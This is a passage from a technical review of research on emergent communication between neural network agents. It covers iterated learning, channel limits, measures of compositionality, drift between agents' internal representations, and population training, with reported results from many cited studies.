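To explain the difference, Guo and colleagues measured how quickly new agents learned three kinds of language: a compositional one, a random one, and one that a pair of agents had invented without iterated learning. With the lists, speakers still learned the compositional language fastest, but listeners learned the invented one faster. Guo and colleagues conclude that iterated learning produces compositional languages only if listeners learn them fastest. Only one of the three formats failed, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested.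 It also doesn't fit well with the results on new objects in the earlier table, where resetting the speaker helped much more than resetting the listener.

A network's prior learning may matter as much as its input. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which large language models played a signalling game over several generations, and their codes changed from holistic to compositional. These models had been trained on human text, so, like the human participants, they probably started with a bias towards words with reusable parts.

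### A weaker result, and a problem with the score

Perkins (2021), in *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks*, got much less structure from a similar procedure. Perkins first copied the human chain directly, with each network learning from a sample of the previous network's messages and no game. The language collapsed until nearly every object had the same message. Removing duplicate messages from the training data, as in the 2008 experiment with people, barely helped. Perkins attributes the collapse to networks learning imperfectly and smoothing over differences, an effect that accumulates over generations.

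Perkins prevented the collapse by giving each agent both a sender and a receiver and training them together to recover the object from the message. One set of experiments used objects with two attributes with 33 possible values each. When the sender passed on its probabilities for each letter, average topographic similarity was 0.30 after five generations, compared with 0.23 for agents trained without generations. Success on objects left out of training rose slightly, from 97% to 98%. When the sender had to send actual letters, training over generations raised topographic similarity from 0.18 to 0.24 and success from 39% to 52%.

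Perkins's score of 0.30 is not comparable with Ren and colleagues' 0.94. Ren and colleagues' alphabet had at least eight letters, so each value could have its own letter and a compositional code could score 1. Perkins used six-letter messages and a four-letter alphabet. A compositional code could use three letters for each attribute, since three letters give 64 possible words. But two such words can differ in one, two or three letters, so the distances between messages vary even when the objects differ in the same number of attributes. About 94% of pairs of objects differ in both attributes, so the object distances used in the score vary little. If the words for the values are chosen arbitrarily, a perfectly compositional code scores only about 0.4 on Perkins's measure. The agents were therefore closer to a compositional code than the score suggests, though Perkins did not see the clear word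 parts that Kirby's early simulations had produced.

With five attributes of ten values each, topographic similarity rose but accuracy on new objects fell. When the sender passed on probabilities, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.28 and accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. When it passed on actual letters, similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.28 and accuracy fell from 65% to 45%. Topographic similarity depends only on the sender, whereas accuracy also depends on the receiver. Perkins suggests that the messages may have become more regular while the receiver's use of them became less regular. The channel was also too small for this task, since six letters from an alphabet of four allow only 4,096 messages for 100,000 objects.

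Perkins also tried pictures of coloured shapes. Training over generations raised topographic similarity from 0.55 to 0.69 with one shape in the picture, from 0.46 to 0.64 with two and from 0.04 to 0.19 with three. The receiver chose among five pictures, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With one shape, success on new pictures rose from 76% to 95%. With two shapes it rose only from 21% to 30%, and with three from 18% to 23%. The improvements levelled off after two or three generations, and individual runs varied a lot.

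### CELEBI: copying the picture instead of the message

The most thorough recent attempt with pictures is CELEBI, a framework that Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) present in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*. The sender describes a picture in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15, and the receiver has to redraw it. Elberg and colleagues tested CELEBI on two collections of computer-controlled scenes. Shapes3D shows simple objects in a coloured room and varies six factors, such as floor colour and object size. MPI3D shows a robot arm with an object and varies seven factors. In both, the test pictures showed new combinations of factor values that had each appeared in training.

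CELEBI adds three mechanisms to iterated learning. The first, progressive decoding, makes the receiver redraw the picture after every symbol instead of only at the end. The loss is

(1/C) × Σ λⁱ × (error after symbol i)

where C is the number of symbols, here ten, and λ is set to 1.5. The error after the last symbol therefore counts about 38 times as much as the error after the first, but the sender still gains by putting useful information early.

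In CELEBI's second mechanism, final-state imitation, a new sender only has to make the old receiver draw the same final picture that the old sender's messages produced, rather than reproduce the messages themselves, as in the usual approach. Any message that leads to that picture will do, so the new sender can find a more regular one. The third mechanism adds a term to the new sender's loss that rewards it for giving different pictures very different messages, which discourages ambiguity.

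The table shows averages over ten runs. Lower error means a better redrawn picture, and the error scales differ between the two collections.

| Training | Shapes3D similarity | Shapes3D error | MPI3D similarity | MPI3D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No iterated learning | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.015 |
| Progressive decoding only | 0.270 | 0.238 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| New senders copy messages | 0.257 | 0.200 | 0.135 | 0.016 |
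| New senders copy final pictures | 0.283 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.020 |
| All three mechanisms | 0.292 | 0.194 | 0.153 | 0.020 |

Ordinary iterated learning, in which new senders copy messages, made almost no difference. Copying final pictures helped more, and the restriction to final pictures seems to matter. When new senders had to match the picture after every symbol, topographic similarity was 0.256 on Shapes3D and 0.137 on MPI3D, about the same as when they copied messages. The full framework had the highest similarity on Shapes3D but did slightly worse on MPI3D than copying final pictures alone.

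These differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but small in absolute terms. Even the best score is far below what Ren and colleagues achieved with ready-made attributes. Part of the gap may come from the training schedule, because Elberg and colleagues repeatedly replaced the sender but kept the same receiver.

It was also harder to identify categories such as shape from CELEBI's messages than from the best of other models' continuous internal representations. Elberg and colleagues tested this by training a small network to recover the factors behind each picture from each kind of representation. On Shapes3D, the network identified categories with 45% accuracy from the messages and 72% from the best continuous model. On MPI3D, the figures were 54% and 58%, though the messages gave better estimates of numerical factors. On a separate measure of how well parts of a code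 match individual factors, CELEBI scored higher than the continuous models (0.11 against 0.05 on Shapes3D and 0.14 against 0.03 on MPI3D), but all the scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Common and rare meanings

In most of these experiments, the values of each attribute were about equally common. Real data are much less even, and a 2026 study suggests that this unevenness can prevent a language from being passed on.

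The study uses agents from *An iterated learning model of language change* (Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton, 2024). Each meaning and its signal are strings of bits (zeros and ones). A pupil learns from a sample of its tutor's signals and also practises turning meanings into signals and back. Without this practice, most meanings ended up with the same few signals, much as in Perkins's first attempt.

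With the practice, Bunyan and colleagues found that the best sample size grew in proportion to the number of bits, even though each extra bit doubles the number of meanings. They estimated that the best sample was about 72 of the 256 meanings with eight bits, and about 114 of the 4,096 with 12 bits. This makes sense if pupils are learning a rule for each bit instead of a list of meanings. Later generations of pupils also learned faster, so the languages had become easier for the networks to learn.

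De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, varied how often 16-bit meanings appeared using Zipf's law, under which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. When they applied this pattern to whole meanings, the agents still developed a stable compositional language within about 30 generations. The most common meanings were the slowest to follow the general rules, probably because pupils saw them often enough to memorise them. Similarly, very common English verbs such as "to be" are irregular.

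The outcome was very different when De Ponte and colleagues applied the pattern to individual bits. The most common bit was 1 in half of the training meanings, the next in a quarter, the next in a sixth, and the rarest in one of every 32. Throughout 50 generations, pupils almost never used exactly the same signal as their tutors for a given meaning. De Ponte and colleagues suggest that pupils had little reason to encode the rarer bits, which were almost always 0 in training.

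This result is worrying for applications to real data, where many features are rare and each has its own frequency. But the test was very strict. Training meanings contained 1.7 ones on average, while the test covered all possible meanings, which average eight, so pupils had to name meanings very unlike the ones they had learned from. They also had to get all 16 bits of each signal right. A pupil that matched each bit independently 80% of the time would reproduce only about 3% of the signals exactly. De Ponte and colleagues found that the signals for the most common bits were considerably more stable than the rest, so the chain was passing on part of the language.

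## Limits on what two agents can say to each other

Iterated learning favours regular codes because each new agent has little time to learn. A simpler approach is to skip the generations and only limit how much each message can carry, which is called a channel bottleneck. If two agents have too few symbols to name every object separately, they may have to build names from parts. The evidence is mixed. Small vocabularies have produced structured codes when researchers combined them with other restrictions, but a very tight limit can make such codes impossible.

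### Few symbols and no memory

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a question-and-answer game between two agents. The game used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four line styles. The answerer saw the object, and the questioner knew which two attributes it had to report. In each round, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. After two rounds, the questioner guessed the values of those two attributes.

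Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects under three sets of limits. The agents won every training game in all three cases, but their success on new objects varied.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

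When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as an arbitrary code for the object, so the agents had no agreed code for new objects.

The next vocabulary had one question for each attribute and one answer for each value, but the agents did not use the symbols that way. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes mattered. The answerer's two replies together picked out one of the 16 combinations of values, so the second reply had no meaning without the first.

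Finally, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and also erased its memory between rounds. The questioner now had a separate question for each attribute, and the answers to each question had fixed meanings. When the question was about colour, for example, 1 always meant blue.

These rules leave the agents almost no alternative. Two replies from four symbols give 16 possible pairs, the same as the number of combinations of colour and shape. To win every time, the agents need a different pair for each combination, so the replies cannot also vary with line style. In the language that emerged, the questioner asked the colour question both when it needed colour and shape and when it needed colour and style. Without memory, the answerer gave the same reply in both cases. That reply could not depend on style in the first case or on shape in the second, so it had to depend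 on colour alone. The same reasoning applies however the agents assign the three questions, as long as the questioner chooses them from its task alone.

The restrictions therefore worked by eliminating the other winning codes, and by this argument both were needed. With memory, the answerer could match the 16 pairs of replies to the 16 combinations arbitrarily. With 12 symbols, its reply about colour could vary with shape. To choose the right vocabulary sizes, Kottur and colleagues also had to know how many attributes and values there were, which is rarely possible with real data. The test was small, since the percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, or 13 new objects with six tasks each.

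### Message length and network size

A compositional code can need longer messages than a holistic one. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five shapes and five colours. A holistic code needs five bits, because 2⁵ = 32 is enough for 25 objects. A compositional code needs six, three for the shape and three for the colour. But an agent has to store 25 names to use the holistic code and only ten to use the compositional one. Limited memory therefore favours the compositional code, while a limit of five bits per message would favour the holistic one.

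Resnick and colleagues tested this with a million objects, each described by six concepts with ten possible values. The speaker sent between 19 and 25 bits, and the listener had to rebuild the description. Numbering the objects takes 20 bits, but giving each concept its own bits takes 6 × 4 = 24. To measure how well the agents separated the concepts, Resnick and colleagues divided the bits into six groups, one for each concept, and calculated the

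residual entropy = (1/6) × Σ H(Cᵢ | bits in group i) / H(Cᵢ)

Here H(Cᵢ) is the uncertainty about concept i before reading the message, and H(Cᵢ | bits in group i) is the uncertainty that remains after reading that concept's bits. The measure uses whichever grouping gives the lowest value. A value of zero means each concept has its own bits.

No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. The smallest networks succeeded only when the channel was wide enough for a compositional code. Larger networks could succeed with fewer than 24 bits, which is possible only if concepts share bits. With 24 bits, the best of ten runs had a residual entropy of zero at every network size above about 72,000 parameters.

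Resnick and colleagues also expected very large networks to memorise their training examples instead of finding the structure. One network with 971,400 parameters did so, scoring 100% in training and 0% on new combinations. However, most networks with up to 1.5 million parameters generalised well, so the experiments found a minimum network size but no maximum.

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) tested many more combinations of objects and channels in a similar rebuilding game. When there were many objects, the agents never learned to communicate if there were only as many possible messages as objects. The smallest channels that worked had on average about six times as many messages as objects, although the channel sizes tested were widely spaced. The form of the channel also mattered. For 2,500 objects, two symbols from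 an alphabet of 100 worked and four symbols from an alphabet of ten did not, even though both allow 10,000 messages. Making the channel much larger than necessary did not reduce success on new objects, contrary to what Kottur and colleagues' results had suggested.

### Two more measures of a code

Topographic similarity does not show which part of a message means what. Chaabouni and colleagues added two measures that do. Both use mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message concerns a single attribute:

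posdis = (1/L) × Σ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

L is the message length, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and H(sⱼ) is how much that symbol varies. The symbol carries the most information about attribute a₁ and the second most about a₂. A position scores 1 if its symbol depends entirely on one attribute, and 0 if it is equally informative about two.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order and asks what the number of times each symbol occurs reveals:

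bosdis = (1/V) × Σ [I(nⱼ; a₁) − I(nⱼ; a₂)] / H(nⱼ)

V is the size of the alphabet, and nⱼ is the number of times symbol j occurs in the message. The table applies all three measures to the compositional and holistic codes from the first section and to a new code. In the new code, a and b mean blue and red, c and d mean box and circle, and the order of the symbols varies.

| | Fixed order | Holistic | Free order |
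|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | aa | ba | ac |
| red box | ba | aa | cb |
| blue circle | ab | ab | da |
| red circle | bb | bb | bd |
| **Positional disentanglement** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bag-of-symbols disentanglement** | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| **Topographic similarity** | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |

The free-order code is easy to read, but its positional score is zero. Its topographic similarity is undefined because any two messages are two edits apart. On the bag-of-symbols measure, the fixed-order code scores worse than the holistic one because the same letters stand for colours in one position and shapes in the other. A low score on one measure may therefore mean only that the code has a different kind of structure.

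### Success on new objects without a readable code

Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents needed no special restrictions to describe new combinations of attributes if the objects were varied enough. For objects with two attributes, accuracy on new objects rose from zero with ten values per attribute to almost perfect with 100.

The number of training examples was only part of the reason. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 10,000 objects from collections of different sizes and trained on 90% of each sample. Accuracy on the other 10% was 92.7% when the sample covered the whole collection, 66.7% when it covered about half, and 22.8% when it covered a quarter. When the sample covers more of the collection, each value of one attribute appears with more values of the other, so the agents get more evidence that the two attributes vary separately.

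The successful codes were often not compositional by any of the three measures. In the task with 100 values and three-symbol messages, runs with over 98% accuracy on new objects had positional scores between 0.02 and 0.72 and topographic similarities between 0.11 and 0.64.

Chaabouni and colleagues examined two of these codes by shuffling symbols between messages. In the code with a positional score of 0.70, the third symbol mainly stood for the first attribute. The listener still got that attribute right 89% of the time when the other symbols were shuffled. It got the other attribute right 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but it resolved ambiguities in the others. In the code with a positional score of 0.05, the listener got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time from any single symbol.

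Both pairs of agents were over 99% accurate on new objects. A person could say what each symbol in the first code does and roughly predict the effect of shuffling it, but could not do this for the second code. Legibility did not reduce accuracy here, but the task did not reward it either.

### Why the studies disagree

Chaabouni and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between success on new objects and any of the three measures in only four of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce. Ren and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success on new objects.

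This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each setting was generally run ten times, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to be almost 0.8 to meet the paper's significance threshold. The range of scores among highly accurate runs is more convincing, since it shows directly that agents can succeed on new objects without a regular code.

Task size probably explains much of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used 64 objects, and Chaabouni and colleagues' agents failed completely on new objects in a task with 100 objects. In such small tasks, agents may need the extra regularity that resets provide. In large tasks, almost every successful pair can describe new objects, so accuracy varies too little for a strong correlation.

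Chaabouni and colleagues also counted only runs that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy, which excludes the kind of failed runs that may have raised Ren and colleagues' correlation. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) reports an experiment by Conklin and Kenny Smith in which, early in training, regularity strongly predicted success on new objects, but the correlation disappeared once the agents were describing new objects reliably.

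Another difference is that Ren and colleagues' listeners were new in every generation. Chaabouni and colleagues tested the effect of this by keeping speakers fixed and training new listeners from scratch, using only speakers from pairs that had reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects. The new listeners learned regular codes faster. For listeners of the original design, positional score had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new objects. Both correlations were lower but still positive for a smaller listener and for one with a different architecture. So a code's regularity may matter little to the listener that developed with it but a lot to one that has to learn it later, as a person trying to read the code would.

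Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argue in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that the usual test on new objects is too easy. Their objects had two attributes with 100 possible values each. They included one value in only three training objects, then tested the agents on the other 196 objects with that value. Agents built to Chaabouni and colleagues' design averaged zero accuracy. Agents with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42%, with large differences between runs. None of the successful runs had low positional and topographic scores, but some runs with high scores failed.

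Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had found. But the new design also made the agents better at using regular codes. When Auersperger and Pecina taught listeners a ready-made compositional language, listeners with the original design averaged 44% on the rare value, while those with the new design averaged 100%. A failure with the original design is therefore not necessarily caused by a flaw in the code.

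Whether a compositional code helps also depends on the listener's task. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) made this point in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* with hand-designed languages, some of which were not compositional but were just as easy to learn as compositional ones. For instance, if a listener had to report c + s and c − s, messages that carried the sum and difference would be more convenient than messages that carried c and s separately.

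The form of the input also matters. In newer experiments, Kaszyński used the same communication system and training procedure for four kinds of data. Scores for how far parts of the message specialised in one property ranged from 0.95 for oscillating springs to 0.50 for static pictures. In the spring task, the first moment shown already revealed the damping, so the data partly separated the properties in advance. With static pictures, the agents were as accurate as the input features allowed, even though their messages were the least specialised.

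Part of the dispute is over what "compositional" means. Conklin argues that human languages have synonyms, ambiguous words and flexible word order, and that the usual measures penalise all of these. His measure of such variation runs from 0 for a perfectly regular code to 1 for a random one. His agents' codes scored between 0.50 and 0.69 on average, depending on network size, and the agents identified about 97.5% of ordinary new objects. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) concludes from this work that humans and neural agents probably had no real mismatch. That seems too strong, because Conklin treats success on new objects as the sign that a code is compositional, and a code that passes this test may still be very hard for a person to read.

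Conklin also found that smaller networks developed more regular codes, which supports Resnick and colleagues' idea about limited memory. The smallest networks had a variation score of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the largest. The trade-off may have been worse performance on a harder set of new objects, where they averaged 73% and the larger networks about 82%, but the difference is uncertain.

### Agents that agree with each other but not with the picture

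All these measures concern messages, but Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined the agents' internal representations in a game with photographs. The speaker saw two pictures and sent one symbol, and the listener had to work out which picture was the target. The agents received the pictures as lists of numbers from a late layer of an image-recognition network, and each agent converted these into its own internal representation.

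Bouchacourt and Baroni compared two representations by calculating how similar every pair of pictures was in each representation, then correlating the two sets of similarities. This is much like topographic similarity, except that it compares two sets of internal activations. The two agents saw the same pictures in one version of the game and different pictures of the same things, such as two different beavers, in the other.

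| Game and outcome | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures, success (96 runs) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same pictures, failure (4 runs) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different pictures, success (19 runs) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different pictures, failure (81 runs) | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Bouchacourt and Baroni expected successful agents' representations to become more similar to each other and to the input, but the representations matched each other almost perfectly and were only weakly related to the input. Pictures of the same thing became less similar in the speaker's representation. The similarity between two pictures of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27, while that between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents had learned to ignore differences within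 a category because the game never required them to tell one dog from another.

The agents could even communicate about random noise. After training on photographs, they picked the right one of two noise patterns 95% of the time in the first version and 87% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. They could do this with a very simple rule, by comparing some numerical property of the two pictures and using one symbol for "the target has more of it" and another for "the target has less". Such symbols would have a consistent use but would not name anything in the picture. Consistent with such a rule, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of noise pairs when Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target.

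Agreement between the agents seems closely tied to successful communication. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents directly on pixels. The correlation between speaker and listener in the layers closest to the message was between 0.62 and 0.85 when communication succeeded, and 0.15 when it failed.

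Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift with a newer image network, DINOv2, in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. Their speaker saw only the target, so it could not compare two pictures, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.84 between topographic similarity and the agents' agreement with each other. They warn that a training method may appear to make messages more structured when it has mainly changed how closely the agents agree.

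In *Collaborative meaning-making* (2025), Kouwenhoven tested 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and the agents drifted from the input in all of them. The drift was greater with smaller vocabularies, perhaps because the agents had to compress the pictures more, but message length made little difference. The drift also occurred with two other image networks.

To prevent the drift, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

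(1 − R_SL) + (1 − R_SI) + (1 − R_LI)

R is the same kind of correlation as in the table above, between speaker and listener (SL), speaker and input (SI), and listener and input (LI). The penalty kept all three high without reducing success in the game. Topographic similarity also rose, but this may be partly because the penalty ties the agents to the same input features that the score uses.

The agents did not improve on a test that required more detailed descriptions, for example to distinguish a picture of a tree that had smashed into a car from one of a car that had smashed into a tree. They still did better than chance on noise. Even a representation that matched the input perfectly would not necessarily be legible, because the input features are the activations of another neural network.

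## Training in populations of agents

Two agents that only talk to each other can settle on a code that means little to anyone else, as in the games with photographs described above. People sometimes do this too. *Shaping representation through communication* (Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which regular conversation partners developed ways of referring to things that people listening in could not follow. Giving each agent many partners might prevent this, because a code that relies on one partner's quirks may fail with the next.

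Human languages offer some support for the idea. Small, isolated communities often have languages full of irregular forms, while languages with many speakers, such as English and Mandarin, tend to be more regular (*Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary*). Raviv and colleagues divided 150 people into groups of different sizes and had them play a signalling game, and the larger groups developed simpler and more consistent languages (described in Rita, Strub and colleagues, *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, 2022). The usual explanation is that people in large groups cannot remember every partner's personal variants, so they settle on words that follow rules (Galke, Ram and Raviv, *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, 2022).

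The evidence from existing languages is disputed. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) cites a recent analysis that found only a very weak correlation between population and simpler grammar. Languages with more speakers also tend to have more adult learners, who may be the real cause of the simplification.

It is also unclear how well the memory argument applies to networks. Suppose a listener has ten partners, and there are 64 objects made from eight colours and eight shapes. If each partner has its own holistic code, the listener must learn 640 names. If the partners share one holistic code, it must learn 64, and if they share a compositional code, only 16 word parts. Group size therefore favours a shared code more directly than a compositional one, because once the partners share a code, the reduction from 64 to 16 is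 the same for two partners as for a thousand. A large network may not even need a shared code, because it can learn all 640 names if it can tell from the messages who sent them.

### Replacing some of the agents

In most population experiments, each round pairs a speaker and a listener at random. They play the game, both learn from the result, and neither receives information about who its partner is. Some researchers also occasionally replace agents with new ones that have random weights. Ren and colleagues did this with a single pair, but in a population the newcomers can learn from agents that already know the language.

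In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained a speaker to describe each of 32 coloured shapes in two symbols, from which a listener had to pick the shape out of five candidates. The same speaker trained for 300,000 steps, either with one listener throughout or with a new listener every 6,000 steps. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with new listeners and fell to 0.51 with a single listener. Speakers succeeded about 97% of the time in both versions, but the codes developed with new listeners were easier to teach to further listeners.

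Li and Bowling expected a larger group of listeners to strengthen this effect, but the effect weakened. When they gave the speaker two listeners and replaced them in turn, topographic similarity reached 0.57, and with ten listeners it stayed at about 0.56. When they replaced all ten at once, it rose to 0.59 again.

They explain this by how much each replacement disrupts the game. The speaker's training rewards success and adds a small bonus for varying its messages. When success falls, the bonus matters more, so the speaker tries other messages and may find some that are easier to learn. A single new listener can only guess, so success drops to 20%. If one of ten listeners is new and the others still succeed about 90% of the time, the average is

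(9 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.83

and the speaker has little reason to change anything. The measured figure was about 82%. The bonus does seem to be essential, because when Li and Bowling halved it, new listeners had too little effect to detect. Extra partners therefore weakened the pressure in this experiment, although they helped slightly when nobody was replaced.

In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) had five questioners and five answerers play Kottur and colleagues' game about the attributes of 64 objects, and replaced one agent of each kind at regular intervals. They also made the test harder by excluding from training every object with certain pairs of values, such as all the green dotted ones.

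In the best configuration, accuracy on the new combinations rose from 13% to 46%. Populations with replacement did better than every alternative, including populations without replacement and single pairs in which one agent was periodically replaced. Populations without replacement usually did better than fixed pairs, but the difference was clear in only two of the four vocabulary and memory settings. Cogswell and colleagues got similar results whether they replaced agents at random, replaced the oldest, or usually replaced the least successful.

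The newcomers were learning the existing language. In one run, an answerer with about 3,000 steps of training already had a somewhat compositional code, which led to the same mistakes as an older answerer's code on green circles, purple circles and red triangles. The code of a pair trained alone for the same time had no such structure. But Cogswell and colleagues had to train the populations for five times as long to give each agent about as much practice as it would get in a single pair.

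### Group size and learning speed

Rita and colleagues tested the effect of population size without replacing agents. Their objects had four attributes with four values each, and the speakers sent ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. As they increased the population from two speakers and two listeners to 20 of each, topographic similarity hardly changed and success on new objects fell slightly. Speakers also became less consistent in the messages they used for the same object.

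Unlike people, the agents in these populations all learned in the same way, so Rita and colleagues varied how often each agent updated its weights after a game. In groups of two speakers and two listeners, fast speakers with slow listeners developed more compositional and more consistent codes, while slow speakers with fast listeners did worse.

A fast listener can learn almost any code before the speaker changes it, so the speaker earns its full reward as soon as every object has its own message. With a slow listener, the speaker gains more from messages that are easy to learn. Rita and colleagues hypothesize that the same mechanism may explain Li and Bowling's result, because a new listener resembles a slow one in not having learned the code yet.

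Larger populations did better once each agent had its own randomly drawn learning speed. Topographic similarity rose by 22% on average between the smallest and largest populations, and it varied half as much between runs. Its correlation with population size was still weak, at 0.21.

Larger populations may have helped only because they were more likely to include agents with extreme speeds. If one listener in ten is very slow, a group of two has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 20 has an 88% chance. Rita and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and another of their results supports it. The small groups with the best ratio of speeds had more compositional codes than any of the large mixed populations, so a researcher who knows which speeds to use may not need a large population.

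### Photographs, imitation and voting

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained much larger populations of agents to communicate about photographs of celebrity faces or pictures from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The speaker sent ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the listener had to pick the right picture out of 1,024.

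Training a population of ten pairs takes about as much compute as training ten separate pairs, so Chaabouni and colleagues compared populations with both the best and the average of ten single pairs. They also tried two ways of using the population. In imitation, the most successful of a few randomly chosen speakers became a teacher, and the others trained to copy its messages. In voting, the listeners combined their guesses after training. The table shows accuracy on new pictures.

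| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair, average | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Single pair, best of ten | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 pairs with imitation | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |
| 50 pairs with imitation and voting | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Increasing the population size alone did not improve performance, and on ImageNet larger populations did slightly worse than the average single pair. Imitation helped on both datasets, but even with imitation and voting, the populations did not match the best single pair on ImageNet. However, that pair's accuracy dropped more than any other group's when noise was added to the images.

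Training on ImageNet took 10.5 hours for one pair of agents, 95 hours for ten pairs and 472 hours for 50, all on the same type of graphics processor. Fifty pairs therefore took 45 times as much computation as one pair, and they were less accurate unless the speakers also imitated each other.

These accuracy gains do not show that the messages became easier for people to read. Voting does not change the messages, and imitation can spread an opaque code as easily as a clear one. In tests with single pairs of agents, Chaabouni and colleagues compared messages about faces with the faces' 40 labelled attributes, such as glasses and blond hair. Topographic similarity between the two was only 0.12 to 0.14 and was not significantly related to accuracy. The agents may have used regular features that nobody had labelled, such as the angle of a smile, but that would not make their messages much easier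 to interpret.

### Changing who adapts to whom

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* that standard population training fails because listeners adapt to each speaker they train with, like the listener in the possibility raised earlier that learns all 640 names. They instead divided the agents into pairs and limited how far agents could adapt across pairs. Each pair then had to communicate well internally while also aligning its code with the others. Agents trained this way were less likely to use several languages at once, and they could communicate with agents they had never trained with.

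Kaszyński added agents for a different purpose, dividing the observations of each object among several speakers so that no speaker saw everything. Kaszyński found that compositional codes then emerged reliably instead of in only some runs, and that a larger message capacity did not explain the improvement. But each speaker had its own part of the message, so Kaszyński had already imposed some of the division.

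Another proposal is to let agents take both roles, as people do. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* mentions this as a possible way to recover the effect of group size. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, tested it in populations of up to 1,000 agents.

In the game, both agents see a small set of colours or pictures. The speaker sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 100 to indicate the target, and the listener tries to pick it out. If the speaker succeeds, it becomes more likely to use the same symbol again. The listener learns what the symbol referred to and also learns to imitate the speaker by using that symbol for the same target. Each agent uses the same internal representations for speaking and listening, so learning to understand a symbol also affects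 what the agent says.

Toquebiau and colleagues measured how often two randomly chosen agents would use the same symbol for the same target. The table shows this agreement for populations of ten agents, with success in the game in brackets. In the last column, half of the agents always spoke and half always listened.

| Material | Both roles, with imitation | Both roles, no imitation | Fixed roles, no imitation |
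|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 93.2% (99.1%) | 76.5% (99.5%) | 5.8% (97.4%) |
| Named objects | 94.1% (99.6%) | 53.8% (99.1%) | 1.6% (97.9%) |
| Faces | 82.7% (97.4%) | 68.4% (98.6%) | 13.8% (88.5%) |
| Everyday scenes | 81.9% (96.5%) | 66.5% (97.9%) | 10.1% (82.6%) |

The agents with fixed roles show that having many partners does not necessarily force agents to share a code. They communicated well about colours and named objects while hardly ever using the same symbols, because each listener had learned every speaker's separate code. Adding imitation raised their agreement on faces only to 18.9%. Fixed roles do not always prevent a shared code, since the speakers in Rita and colleagues' much smaller world of 256 objects largely agreed with each other.

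A smaller vocabulary also pushed agents with fixed roles towards a common code. On faces, their agreement was 81% with ten symbols, 18% with 100 and 6% with 500, but ten symbols were too few to play the game well. Agents that played both roles settled on 31 to 35 commonly used symbols whenever the vocabulary had at least 35.

The number of agents again made little difference. With equal practice per agent, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 reached agreement of 91.2%, 91.6% and 92.0% on named objects, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. The largest population needed 50 million games in total, and the smallest needed 500,000.

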